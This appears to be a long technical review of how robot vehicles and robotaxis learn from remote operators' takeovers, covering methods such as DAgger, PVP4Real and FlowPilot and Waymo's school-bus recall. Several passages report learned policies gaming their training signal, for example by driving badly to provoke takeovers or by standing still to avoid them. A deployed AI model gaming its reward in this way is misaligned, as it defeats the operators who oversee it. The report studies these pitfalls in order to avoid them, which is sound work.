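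The network also learns to predict the parts of the map that the vehicle can't yet see. For each moment in a recording, Triest and colleagues built the map the vehicle would have after driving further, and trained the network to predict it. This training needs no human labels. On held-out recordings from the main test site, it reduced the average distance between planned and human paths from 1.77 metres to 1.39 metres.

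Finally, the network predicts a range of possible costs for each cell. Suppose one cell's cost is certainly 0.3, while another's is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Both average 0.3, but the worse half of the second cell's range averages 0.5. A cautious planner uses that figure and avoids the uncertain cell.

Triest and colleagues tested four versions on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, on a snowy course about 1.4 kilometres long. Each collision reported below also counts as an intervention.

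| Version | Interventions | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, no filling in | 4 | 1 | 4.3 m/s |
| Learned costs, filling in | 2 | 2 | 4.8 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula, filling in | 1 | 1 | 5.2 m/s |
| Learned costs, filling in, cautious about uncertainty | 1 | 0 | 4.5 m/s |

The most interesting obstacle was a set of traffic cones on the trail, because the training data contained none. The planner with learned costs and filling in went through the cones without the caution about uncertainty, but drove around them into the grass once that caution was added. This is roughly what a builder wants in unforeseen conditions, since the network had not learned about cones but its uncertainty about them still led the vehicle to avoid them.

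The table reports one run per version, so a difference of one intervention means little. The paper's abstract claims up to 80% fewer navigation errors, but a drop from four interventions to one is 75%. The higher figure seems to count collisions twice. The hand-designed formula also did well. It was the fastest and needed only one intervention, though that was a collision. It used predicted terrain types and shapes with coefficients tuned by inverse optimal control, which makes it the closest of the four versions to the Army method.

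A builder should also check how the software's caution changes with speed. The software is more cautious at high speed and less cautious at low speed, which keeps the vehicle from getting stuck in harmless vegetation. But if the vehicle slowed down for a real hazard, the software would also become less cautious about that hazard.

This flexibility requires more data. TravSUITE learned from about four hours of expert driving across all four seasons, while the Army robot learned from six short drives. One more correction from a soldier would probably make little difference to a network trained on that much driving, unless the software gave it extra weight. Triest and colleagues did not test learning during operation or use their operators' interventions to train the vehicle.

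*From Language Priors to Field Adaptation* (Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine rich features with quick adaptation by leaving the foundation model unchanged and training only about 8,200 parameters on top of it. A language model first supplies 307 general comparisons between kinds of ground, which give the robot a starting guess. People then correct that guess by pointing to two spots in a picture and marking which is easier to cross, or that they are equal.

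On a public collection of off-road images, the starting guess disagreed with human judgements in 26% of cases, according to one of three versions of the measure. Training on the full collection reduced this to 12%, about as good as a network trained specifically for the task. The starting guess helped most when there were few training images. Schwaiger and colleagues have not yet used the system to drive a robot. Doing so could be risky, because the description that best matched one of the types of ground it rated highly was "ditch".

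None of this helps when a flood softens grass without changing how it looks. A foundation model will give the grass nearly the same numbers as before, so the operator's detour will be as hard to explain as it was with the Army maps.

### Ground where nobody drove

A demonstration shows where a driver went, but much less clearly why they didn't go elsewhere. Ground beside the path may be dangerous, slightly slower or equally good. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) cautions that driven routes also reflect habit and familiarity, so a close match to them shows agreement with drivers rather than the quality of the route. The same caution applies to the Army's distance scores.

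Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, measured how much the labelling of undriven ground matters. They trained a small network to recognise good ground from recordings of driving, rather than using inverse optimal control. In one version, only the strip under the wheels counted as good. Two others extended the label to the rest of the surface, so that a drive along one side of a dirt track marked the whole track as good. A fourth learned from hand-labelled pictures.

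All four versions drove a Husky around the same route of about 1.1 kilometres on one day. The two that extended the label needed 3 interventions each, the hand-labelled version 7 and the strip-only version 8. The hand-labelled version had been the most accurate of the four on a standard set of images, so accuracy on images did not guarantee less human help. These totals include minor interventions, where the terrain estimate was right but the planner couldn't manage a sharp turn.

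Bonilla and colleagues partly attribute their result to the robot having learned from its own platform's experience, but in describing their method they say the recordings came from an all-terrain vehicle, which is much larger than a Husky. They also warn that a robot able to crush a bush will label bushes as good ground, and that a smaller robot may inherit the label and get stuck. Rogers hopes that one soldier's correction could serve a whole fleet, but for the same reason, sharing corrections is safest among vehicles of the same size, weight and wheels.

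When both branches of a fork are passable, a single demonstration follows only one and makes the other look wrong. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem with satellite images. They used a vehicle's recorded experience to estimate which ground in the images it could cross, then planned routes to many distant goals. These routes became extra training examples for a network that uses only the vehicle's own camera when driving. The researchers report that their approach reduced human interventions in real-world tests on five courses, which totalled more than 1.5 kilometres of driving.

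People can also supply the missing information by marking paths that the robot should not take. *CRESTE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) combines such markings, collected in difficult scenes, with ordinary demonstrations. In six urban environments, the robot needed 70% fewer interventions per mission than with earlier methods, and completed one two-kilometre mission in an unfamiliar area with a single intervention. Marking a bad path requires only a picture, so a remote operator could do it after a call, even if the link is too poor for driving or the robot has already moved on.

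### Operators who disagree

The Army method treats all demonstrations as examples of one preference. If half the operators in the worked example took path A and half took path B, the average counts would equal the model's initial expected counts. The weights would stay at zero, and the robot would learn nothing.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, designed a system to address this problem. Fifteen people each drove an out-of-sight robot over a hillside near Beijing 15 times, using a local 5G link. They could take a short, steep route or a longer, gentler one. The researchers used a questionnaire about risk and efficiency to classify four operators as aggressive, six as neutral and five as conservative.

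The software learns five alternative cost maps and five speed maps from these drives, again using maximum-entropy learning for the costs. A single setting determines how it combines them. Suppose the five maps give a cell costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The aggressive setting uses their average, 0.3. The conservative setting uses the highest, 0.7, so the vehicle avoids ground that has a high cost in even one map. For speed, the aggressive setting uses the highest of the five values and the conservative setting uses the lowest.

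Meng and colleagues tested the result on people whose drives were not used in training. With the matching setting, the recommended paths were on average 0.17 metres from those of an aggressive operator and 0.15 metres from those of a conservative one. With the opposite setting, the distance rose to about 0.6 metres. With the neutral setting, it was about 0.3 metres for both operators. Each figure comes from a single person, so the test shows that the setting works as intended but not how well it would fit other operators.

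PATH recommends a route and speed to someone who is still driving, so it might make teleoperation easier without reducing how often it is needed. Participants predicted a workload of 34.7 out of 100 without the recommendations and 22.2 after seeing them. Meng and colleagues rightly avoid claiming that PATH caused the reduction, because everyone gave the two ratings in the same order and the ratings were predictions.

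A commander may not want each robot to copy its operator's risk tolerance. A robot carrying a casualty, for example, should drive conservatively no matter who trained it. If the risk preference is a separate setting, the commander can change it to suit the mission without new demonstrations.

*Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) describes an even more direct way to change a robot's preferences. The operator clicks on two patches of ground in an image and sets how strongly the robot should prefer one to the other. Because the model has already trained on many kinds of preference, it can produce a new cost map from a few of these choices without retraining. After a flood, an operator could rank gravel above wet grass in seconds, without having to deal with contradictory old drives. But the operator still has to know which patch is safer, and a video image may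 not show whether wet grass will support a wheel.

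## Learning from the moments when an operator takes over

Unlike the terrain methods, some systems train the driving policy itself, so a takeover can also teach the vehicle when to brake or how to get around a parked bicycle. The simplest approach, called behavioural cloning or plain imitation, is to record people driving well and train a network to reproduce their driving. It tends to fail on long drives even when the network copies the drivers very accurately.

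### Why copying good driving is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot learns from recordings in which a person keeps it in the middle of the sidewalk. One day it drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb. The person never drifted, so no recording shows the view from there or how to get back. The robot's next action is therefore less reliable, and the drift grows. This is distribution shift again, this time caused by the policy's own actions.

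Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. A drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the human expert encounters, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. Compared with the expert's driving,

extra cost of plain imitation ≤ T² × ε

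With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 100. That is already the maximum for a 100-step drive, so the limit gives no guarantee for a policy that is right 99% of the time.

That is the worst case. For a more concrete example, suppose the robot has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers, so that every later step is bad too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up gives an average of about 37 bad steps in a 100-step drive and about 114 in a 200-step drive, so doubling the length of the drive roughly triples the number of bad steps.

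The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The policy drives, and the software records the situations it gets into. An expert then supplies the action they would have taken in each one. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. Apart from a small constant, the limit becomes

extra cost with DAgger ≤ u × T × ε

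Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself encounters, and u is the largest number of bad steps that one mistake can add if the expert drives from then on. With u = 1 and the same T and ε, the limit is 1 bad step instead of 100.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. A policy that has to cope with odd positions as well as normal ones may not keep its error rate down to 1%. Also, u is small only when the expert could quickly undo the mistake. A robot that has rolled off a high kerb or sunk into the mud of the hurricane street may be unable to continue that day. In that case u can be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again.

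### What a takeover reveals

In DAgger, people have to demonstrate steering while the policy has some or all of the control, which is unnatural. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that drivers perceive this as a lag in the controls and start to steer differently, which spoils the data. DAgger can also be dangerous, because a half-trained policy is driving. In their version, the human decides when to take over and then has full control until handing it back.

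A takeover of this kind provides three pieces of evidence:

- The operator's action was acceptable in that situation.
- The action it replaced was not.
- The driving that the operator left alone was tolerable.

None of these is certain, and the last depends on somebody watching. A person who walks behind a robot and does nothing is, in effect, approving its driving. In a fleet with one agent for 43 cars, an hour may pass without an intervention only because nobody was watching.

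When the vehicle itself called for help, the operator's takeover is also weaker evidence that the replaced action was a mistake. By then the vehicle has usually stopped, and stopping was probably right. Software that labels every replaced action as a mistake would train the vehicle to stop and call for help less often. A builder should therefore log calls for help separately from interventions, and never use a correct stop as an example of bad driving.

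HG-DAgger trains only on the operator's actions. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All the policies began with 10,000 recorded human actions and then went through five more rounds of training, each adding at most 2,000 more. Over the first 5,000 samples of the road test, the plain-imitation policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. With so few events, the researchers treat the result only as a reason for further testing.

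One study also used the timing of takeovers to set a threshold for when driving was becoming risky. The policy was a group of networks, and the software recorded how much they disagreed each time the person took control. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, runs that started with disagreement above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it. A builder could use such a threshold to decide when a vehicle should call for help, and it would be better than a guess. It would still miss errors on which the networks agree.

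*LaND*, a 2020 system by Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, ignores how the person steered. Its network looks at the camera image and a series of possible steering commands, and predicts the probability that each step will end with a person switching off the autonomy. The robot then picks the commands with the lowest

total cost = sum of predicted takeover probabilities + weight × deviation from the intended direction

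The training data covered 17.4 kilometres of sidewalk and six hours of driving, with 1,926 takeovers. On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 metres for plain imitation. The comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage, because Kahn and colleagues trained both policies on the same data from the robot's own driving. They removed the last two metres before each takeover for the imitation policy, but that policy still mostly copied an imperfect robot.

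Their other experiment tests more directly whether a robot needs less help with experience. The robot drove 1.3 kilometres of unfamiliar sidewalk, trained on the recordings and drove the same stretch again. The average distance between takeovers rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, which reduced the number of takeovers from about 13 to about 6. The robot learned from its own failures on that stretch, but the result doesn't show how much it would have improved on a different street.

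Avoiding takeovers is also a risky goal if it is the only one. The LaND robot controlled only its steering. A robot that also controlled its speed might learn to avoid takeovers by standing still, unless the operator also took over when it was too slow.

### PVP4Real: training a robot in 15 minutes

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes PVP4Real, a system that uses all three kinds of evidence. While the robot drives, PVP4Real trains a policy network and a second network that estimates a value Q for taking action a in situation s. Q is high for actions that people seem to want.

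At each step of a takeover, the software has both the human's action and the one the robot would have taken. It pushes the first towards +1 and the second towards −1:

takeover loss = (Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, robot action) + 1)²

Suppose a person brakes for a pedestrian when the policy would have driven on. If the network assigns braking a value of 0.2 and driving on a value of 0.6, the loss is 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2. Most of the loss comes from the value for driving on, which is too high, so that value changes most.

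The software also uses the driving that nobody interrupted. It does not copy those actions, since some may have been poor. Instead it requires neighbouring values to agree:

consistency loss = (Q(s, a) − γ × highest Q in the next situation)²

The discount γ is slightly below 1. This spreads the +1 and −1 labels to earlier situations, so a few seconds of correction can affect the values of many steps. The policy network then minimises

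policy loss = −Q(s, policy's action) − log π(human action | s)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an action. The first term favours actions with high values. The second applies only during takeovers and keeps the policy close to what the person did.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) describes the forerunner of PVP4Real. It also reports a test of a seemingly simpler method, which rewarded the robot with +1 whenever a person was driving well. The policy learned nothing useful, because it could collect the reward by driving badly enough that the person always took over.

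PVP4Real may have a milder form of the same problem. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q-OIL* that if a bonus for human corrections spreads backwards to earlier actions, it reinforces the ones that led to the takeover. They use two value networks to prevent this. PVP4Real's labels also spread backwards, so the same effect seems possible, though training may have been too short for it to matter.

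Peng, Liu and Zhou tested PVP4Real on a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics and a four-legged Unitree Go2. The wheeled robot had to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and people, using only colour and depth images. Both robots had to follow a person around an empty car park from about 4 metres away, using the outline that a separate detector drew around the person. Each policy trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of human supervision, within 15 minutes overall. The plain-imitation policy learned from about 2,000 steps of human driving.

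The table gives success rates over 20 trials per test.

| Test | Wheeled, imitation | Wheeled, PVP4Real | Legged, imitation | Legged, PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: no obstacles | 25% | 100% | – | – |
| Corridor: fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% | – | – |
| Corridor: person walking nearby | 45% | 90% | – | – |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% | – | – |
| Following: straight line | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
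| Following: left curve | 60% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Following: right curve | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Following: sharp turn | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| Following: sudden stop | 45% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

The sharp turn is the best evidence for training on the robot's own mistakes. Nobody demonstrated a sharp turn during training. In ordinary human driving the person ahead rarely leaves the camera's view, so the imitation policy had little chance to learn what to do when that happened, and it lost the person at the sharp turn every time. With PVP4Real, the robot lost sight of people while it was still learning, and the operator showed it how to recover.

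On the real robots, Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real only with plain imitation. An HG-DAgger policy would also have received corrections for its own mistakes, so without that comparison we can't tell how much the value network adds. An 85% success rate past fixed obstacles is impressive after a quarter of an hour but far too low for a public sidewalk, so the method is more convincing as a quick way to teach a narrow skill.

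### FlowPilot: 300 hours of driving, then a few corrections

FlowPilot, a system for sidewalk robots, starts from much more data. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained it on driving recordings from a mix of robots, then used about 300 hours of video from 281 robots that people had teleoperated along sidewalks in several cities. The policy needs one ordinary camera and a rough satellite position, and plans a path for the next 4 seconds.

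Planning a single path works poorly on sidewalks. If half the operators pass a parked scooter on the left and half on the right, the average of their paths goes through the scooter. FlowPilot therefore uses 64 standard path shapes, called anchors, which the software found by grouping the recorded paths. The network gives each anchor a probability, picks one and adjusts it to the scene.

The researchers then let the robot drive while a person watched its planned path and took over when necessary. Each takeover produced a pair: the path the person drove and the one the policy had planned. The software finds the nearest anchor to each and minimises

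preference loss = −log σ(β × (log p(preferred anchor) − log p(rejected anchor)))

Here p is the network's probability for an anchor, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If β is 1 and the network assigns a probability of 0.2 to the human's anchor and 0.5 to its own, the loss is about 1.25. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to about 0.34.

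When both paths belong to the same anchor, the difference is always zero, so the policy learns nothing from this term. That could easily happen if the person's only change was to keep 20 centimetres further from a wall. A separate part of the training handles such cases by pulling the adjusted path towards the one the person drove. Another term penalises the policy for moving far from its original behaviour.

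He and colleagues report about 13,000 frames of intervention data for this stage, or roughly 11 minutes at 20 frames a second, compared with 300 hours of teleoperation. They describe the data as a mixture of real takeovers and simulated ones performed by a path-planning program. The figure may not cover everything, since the simulation tests alone used sets of 46,000 to 91,000 frames.

Those tests show why the penalty for straying is necessary. They used 20-metre stretches of sidewalk with obstacles, 300 trials per method, and three simulated robots. One resembled the robots in the training data, and the other two had different cameras and handling.

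| Training after the base policy | Familiar robot | First new robot | Second new robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 29% | 24% |
| Copying takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 31% | 27% | 23% |
| Preferences, no penalty for straying | 29% | 21% | 26% |
| Preferences with the penalty | 55% | 44% | 35% |

Training the policy to copy the operators' takeovers made all three robots perform worse than leaving the policy alone. Other good policies could also get worse if a builder trains them on a week of corrections, because a small set of unusual moments can displace what a policy learned from ordinary driving. Mixing in plenty of the old data is another way to prevent this loss.

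With the full method, the second new robot succeeded more often but also collided in 49% of trials, up from 21%. The base policy had mostly failed on this robot by running out of time, while the trained policy got further and hit more things.

For the tests on real sidewalks, He and colleagues used two measures:

IR (intervention rate) = distance driven by the human ÷ total distance

NIR (normalised intervention rate) = number of takeovers ÷ distance travelled

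The tests covered 16 routes in eight settings, totalling about 2.8 kilometres. A person took over whenever the robot came too close to something or drifted off the walkable area. After the preference training, IR fell by 40.0%, from 0.020 to 0.012, and NIR fell by 52.1%, from 0.073 to 0.035.

If each version drove the 2.8 kilometres once, the distance driven by the operator fell from about 56 metres to 34. The number of takeovers is less clear because the paper gives no unit of distance for NIR. Zhang and colleagues, whom it cites for the measure, count interventions per 100 metres. If the paper does the same, takeovers fell from about two to one over the whole drive, which could easily be luck. If it counts per metre, they fell from about 200 to 100, but then the average takeover lasted less than 40 centimetres. The simulated results fit the per-metre reading better. Anyone relying on the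 52.1% would need the raw counts.

He et al. report that both measures also fell in a longer test of about 17.8 kilometres, at dusk and at night in five urban blocks, which makes it more likely that the improvement was real. But they only compared the policy before and after one round of training. They did not follow a fleet for months to see whether training on each new batch of takeovers made the next batch smaller.

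FlowPilot still gets stuck when there is little room. In one failure it stopped repeatedly between pedestrians and other robots until a person intervened, and in another it waited at a crossing and never moved on. Cautious failures like these keep remote operators busy.

### What spoils the records

Late takeovers are probably the most common problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the operator takes over just before the robot would crash, it learns to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not to stay on the path.

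Zhu and colleagues' human experts took over late without being told to. Sometimes they failed to react, and sometimes they waited to see whether the vehicle would recover by itself. Zhu and colleagues also expect people to trust a policy more as it improves and so to step in later, which would make the data worse. To correct for the delay, they ask the expert afterwards roughly how late each takeover was, and use the answers to estimate which earlier actions caused it. This method outperformed those that ignore the delay, but only in simulation.

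*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each car had a driver on board and saved the 30 seconds before and after the takeover. If the driver swerves around a street cleaner, the recording from two seconds earlier shows the car heading straight and then swerving late. A policy that copies this recording will also swerve late.

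The researchers' software makes the driver's manoeuvre start 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. This works for the street cleaner, but on a curved ramp an earlier turn can run into the kerb. The software therefore adds the car's own alternative plans, with random variations, and a second network scores them all. That network learned to give high scores to paths close to good driving and low scores to whatever the car did in the six seconds before a takeover. The software replaces the recorded path only if a new one scores clearly higher.

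This also helps with needless takeovers. A driver may grab the wheel because they are nervous or have changed their mind about the route, and copying their response would discourage a good manoeuvre. Because the car's original plans are among the candidates, one of them can still be chosen.

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained policies on 587 difficult scenes rebuilt from real recordings. The original policy failed in 171 of them. Copying the takeovers directly reduced this to 145, and copying corrected records of them reduced it to 108. Direct copying also made the car slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in. The other traffic replayed its recorded movements and could not react to the car, so the results may not hold on real roads. Still, they suggest that correcting the takeover records improved the policy more than adding the uncorrected records did.

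The link to a remote operator adds delay. With Motional's delays, a car moving at 10 mph is 1.7 metres past the position shown on the operator's screen by the time a command reaches it. If the log pairs the command with the camera image from the moment it arrives, the policy learns to brake or turn 1.7 metres too late. The builder should instead pair each command with the image that was on the operator's screen when the command was sent, and ideally allow for reaction time as well.

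Even a prompt correction may not be a good one. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a recovery includes positions nobody would want to repeat. Teegavarapu and colleagues watched eight people supervise simulated robot arms in three tasks, and the people's corrections scored worse than their ordinary demonstrations. People tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while. The robot's latest action looked about as good then as at other times, so blaming that action would often be a mistake. The study used robot arms rather than vehicles, but a soldier watching a robot stall in front of a puddle may well behave the same way.

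In the same study, some corrections followed a different strategy from the policy's, such as grasping an object from the other side. Both strategies worked, so treating the human's as the only right answer would have made the policy less consistent. FlowPilot's anchors can represent left and right routes separately, but a takeover still marks one as inferior. If operators just have different habits, the software should not learn that either route is wrong.

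Missing context is harder to repair. Kelly and colleagues' mathematics allows for a person who knows more than the policy can observe. For example, a soldier may turn a robot away from a street because a radio message warned of a sniper. The recording shows no reason for the turn, so the robot may learn to avoid something irrelevant, such as the street's brown doors. A remote operator may instead know less than the vehicle, whose laser scanner may have detected a person the video did not show. A short menu of reasons after each takeover, including "information the vehicle did not have", would identify many of these cases.

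Many published methods avoid such problems by using software as the expert. *TakeAD* (2025), for example, combines DAgger with preference training, but its takeovers come from a program that steps in when set conditions are met. This is useful for developing an algorithm but provides little evidence of how well it would work with tired operators on a poor connection.

### A driven path, a yes-or-no signal, or advice

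A driven path contains far more information than a yes-or-no signal. Three seconds of teleoperation, recorded ten times a second, give the policy 30 situations with an example of what to do in each. A press of the stop button shows only that something just before it was unacceptable. LaND learned from such signals, but it had 1,926 of them, or about one every nine metres. A robotaxi has to fail far less often than that to be on the road, so it would provide far fewer signals over the same distance.

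Recorded paths and takeover signals work better together. When Ren and colleagues trained their scoring network only to match recorded paths, the policy succeeded in 77.2% of scenes. Adding a signal that indicated only that a takeover was coming raised this to 81.4%. The path shows what to do, and the signal stops the software from treating the driving that led up to the takeover as a good example.

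This matters for robotaxis because most of their remote staff never drive the cars. The advice these staff give can still be used as training data, but each kind of advice trains a different part of the system.

| What the operator does | What the software can learn | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the vehicle | What to do at each moment, including how to recover | The action is late or fits an older image |
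| Chooses one of several suggested paths | That path is better than the others | All the suggestions were poor |
| Draws a path | A route the planner had missed | It does not show how to steer or when to brake |
| Answers a question | A label for what the sensors detected | A wrong answer becomes a wrong label |
| Stops the vehicle | The preceding action was unacceptable | It does not show what to do instead |

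When an operator chooses a path, the software gets the same kind of pair that FlowPilot gets from a takeover, without anybody having to drive. Operators also find this the easiest way to help, so a company could collect many such choices with little effort. But the car is usually standing still when the operator chooses, so the choices will not teach it to recover from a drift or brake smoothly for a child.

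Words can also provide training for the moments before a takeover, when there is no good path to copy. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues, some of them at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, trained a network to write a short instruction and then follow it. For the second before each takeover, they gave it the instruction it should have produced, such as to stop now to avoid a collision. Together with further training in reconstructed scenes, this increased the average time to collision by 11.76% over an earlier system. They used a simulated expert and generated the instructions automatically from the cause of each takeover. A remark from a remote operator, such as "that lorry is parked", might serve the same purpose, but the experiment did not test this.

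Remote agents' answers need checking before they become training labels. In the Austin school-bus case, the agent's "No" let one car proceed. If that answer had gone into the training data, it would have labeled pictures of a stopped school bus "not a school bus with active signals", and the next software update could have spread the error to the whole fleet. Getting a second opinion is much easier after the call than during it, because a reviewer can study the recording with no vehicle waiting and can see what happened next.

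Production cars may have an advantage in collecting these records because each has a driver who is supposed to be watching all the time. Ren and colleagues, who list a contact at the Chinese carmaker Changan, used takeovers that the cars saved automatically, and they propose sending the retrained policy back to the cars as an over-the-air update. A driverless fleet gets recordings mainly when a vehicle calls for help, so it will have few corrections for errors that a vehicle makes confidently, without calling. It has to find those errors through crash reports, complaints from the police and random reviews of recordings.

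## Testing an update and measuring whether vehicles need less help

An operator's correction reaches the rest of a fleet in a new software version. That version may fix the original problem but create another, so it needs testing before it drives any vehicle. Once it is on the road, the company still has to find out whether its vehicles need less help, mostly by counting the right events over enough miles.

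### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best publicly documented case of a bad update and an attempted repair. Engineers found the cause and changed the code; as far as the record shows, the software did not learn the repair from remote operators. But an update trained on operators' corrections would have to pass the same tests.

The cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused the fault only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and set off again while the bus's stop arm was still out.

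Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, and Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo validated a fix and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, then filed the recall in December.

The violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four between 11 December and 12 January, bringing the Austin school district's count for the school year to 24. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026),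 the regulator did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. The Straits Times reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the fix worked. The regulator gave a share of incidents without the miles driven, and the total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The missing mileage matters a great deal because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA (2025) opened its first investigation that October, and more than four million by February.

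If the regulator's count ran from 22 September to the end of March, it covered about 16 million miles in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and about 57 million in the 19 weeks after, at an average of three million a week. If the fix had no effect, 78% of the incidents would have occurred in the later period. "A majority" could mean either 55% or 90%. At 55%, the rate per mile would have fallen by about two thirds, while at 90% it would have risen to two and a half times its earlier level.

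Waymo's reply also has a weakness, because a citation requires a camera on the bus, someone to review the video and police who follow it up. In a city without cameras, Waymo could go years without a citation however its cars drove. The reply is more convincing in Austin, where all 519 of the district's buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The period from the end of March to early November included about five months of school. If citations had continued at even one a month, the chance of none in that time would be under 1%. So the cars probably did improve, provided they were still driving past the same buses at the same hours.

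Violations most likely continued after the fix Waymo had validated because several faults led to the same offence and the recall dealt with one of them. According to the NTSB, on 12 January the car stopped correctly and asked for help, then drove on because the remote agent gave the wrong answer. A repair to the car's own reasoning about blocking a bus would not prevent that error. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the schools in Atlanta count nine violations since May 2025. If any of those came before the August release, they too had some other cause.

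Austin's police compared Waymo unfavorably with human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles in all, and about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because the same software drives all its cars in the city and so encounters far more buses than any one person does. But shared software is also supposed to be the great advantage of a fleet, since one repair reaches every car.

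### Five steps before and during a release

The developer should start by writing down a pass mark, then replay the recording of the original failure through the new software. If the failure involved a school bus, the car must stay stopped until the bus's lights are off and its stop arm has folded. "No collision" would not be a useful pass mark, because Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault.

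A recording is accurate only until the new software acts differently from the old version. In the bus case, the recording shows the car driving on past the bus, but the new software would have kept it still, so from that moment a simulator has to generate what the car would have sensed. Replay is also weak evidence that an update works if the recording was in the training data, since a network can memorise it. A developer who trains on operators' corrections should keep some recordings of each kind of failure out of the training set.

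The next step is to vary the case. The bus can be ahead, behind, oncoming or at a junction. Its lights can be on with the arm in or out, or everything can be off. Combining these four positions and three signal states with four lighting conditions, three traffic patterns and three responses from the remote agent (yes, no and silence) gives 432 cases, which a simulator can easily run. Some must be cases where the car should drive on, such as a parked bus with its signals off, because otherwise an update that makes the car stop for anything large and yellow could pass.

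Physical tests are slower, and it's easy to trust them too much. In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Waymo has said it worked with the district to collect data on light patterns, so the session may have been more for gathering data than for testing. If it was a test, it varied the look of the buses, but according to the recall, the fault was in a calculation about blocking traffic, which an empty parking lot may never trigger.

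It was also far too short to rule out a rare fault. If a car fails once in 1,000 encounters, it has a 90% chance of getting through 100 encounters without a mistake. A rule of thumb for a test with no failures is

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean encounters.

Then the developer has to check that the vehicle has not lost old skills. In Waymo's August release, for example, a change to prediction made the cars worse at waiting for buses. Learned updates carry the same risk. FlowPilot's simulated robots got worse after training that only copied takeovers. The usual check is to run the old and new versions on the same large set of scenes and look at every scene where the result changed. Suppose that out of 10,000 scenes, the new version solves 60 that the old one failed and fails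 40 that the old one solved. The net gain of 20 is barely distinguishable from luck. Worse, a manager who sees only the total will not know about the 40 new failures, or whether any of them involve children.

After that, the new version can run on real vehicles without controlling them, which engineers call shadow mode. The old software drives while the new version receives the same sensor data, and the vehicle records what the new version would have done. Waymo's safety chief says the company's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so the whole fleet could supply the 3,000 encounters in about a week. Shadow mode also gives the fairest comparison of calls for help, because both versions are tested on the same roads in the same weather.

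Its weakness is that the new version's decisions don't affect what happens next. The test can't show whether the new version would recover after drifting towards a kerb, or what would have happened if it had waited for the bus when the old version drove on. It also can't show how a call for help would have turned out, since no operator answers the new version's calls.

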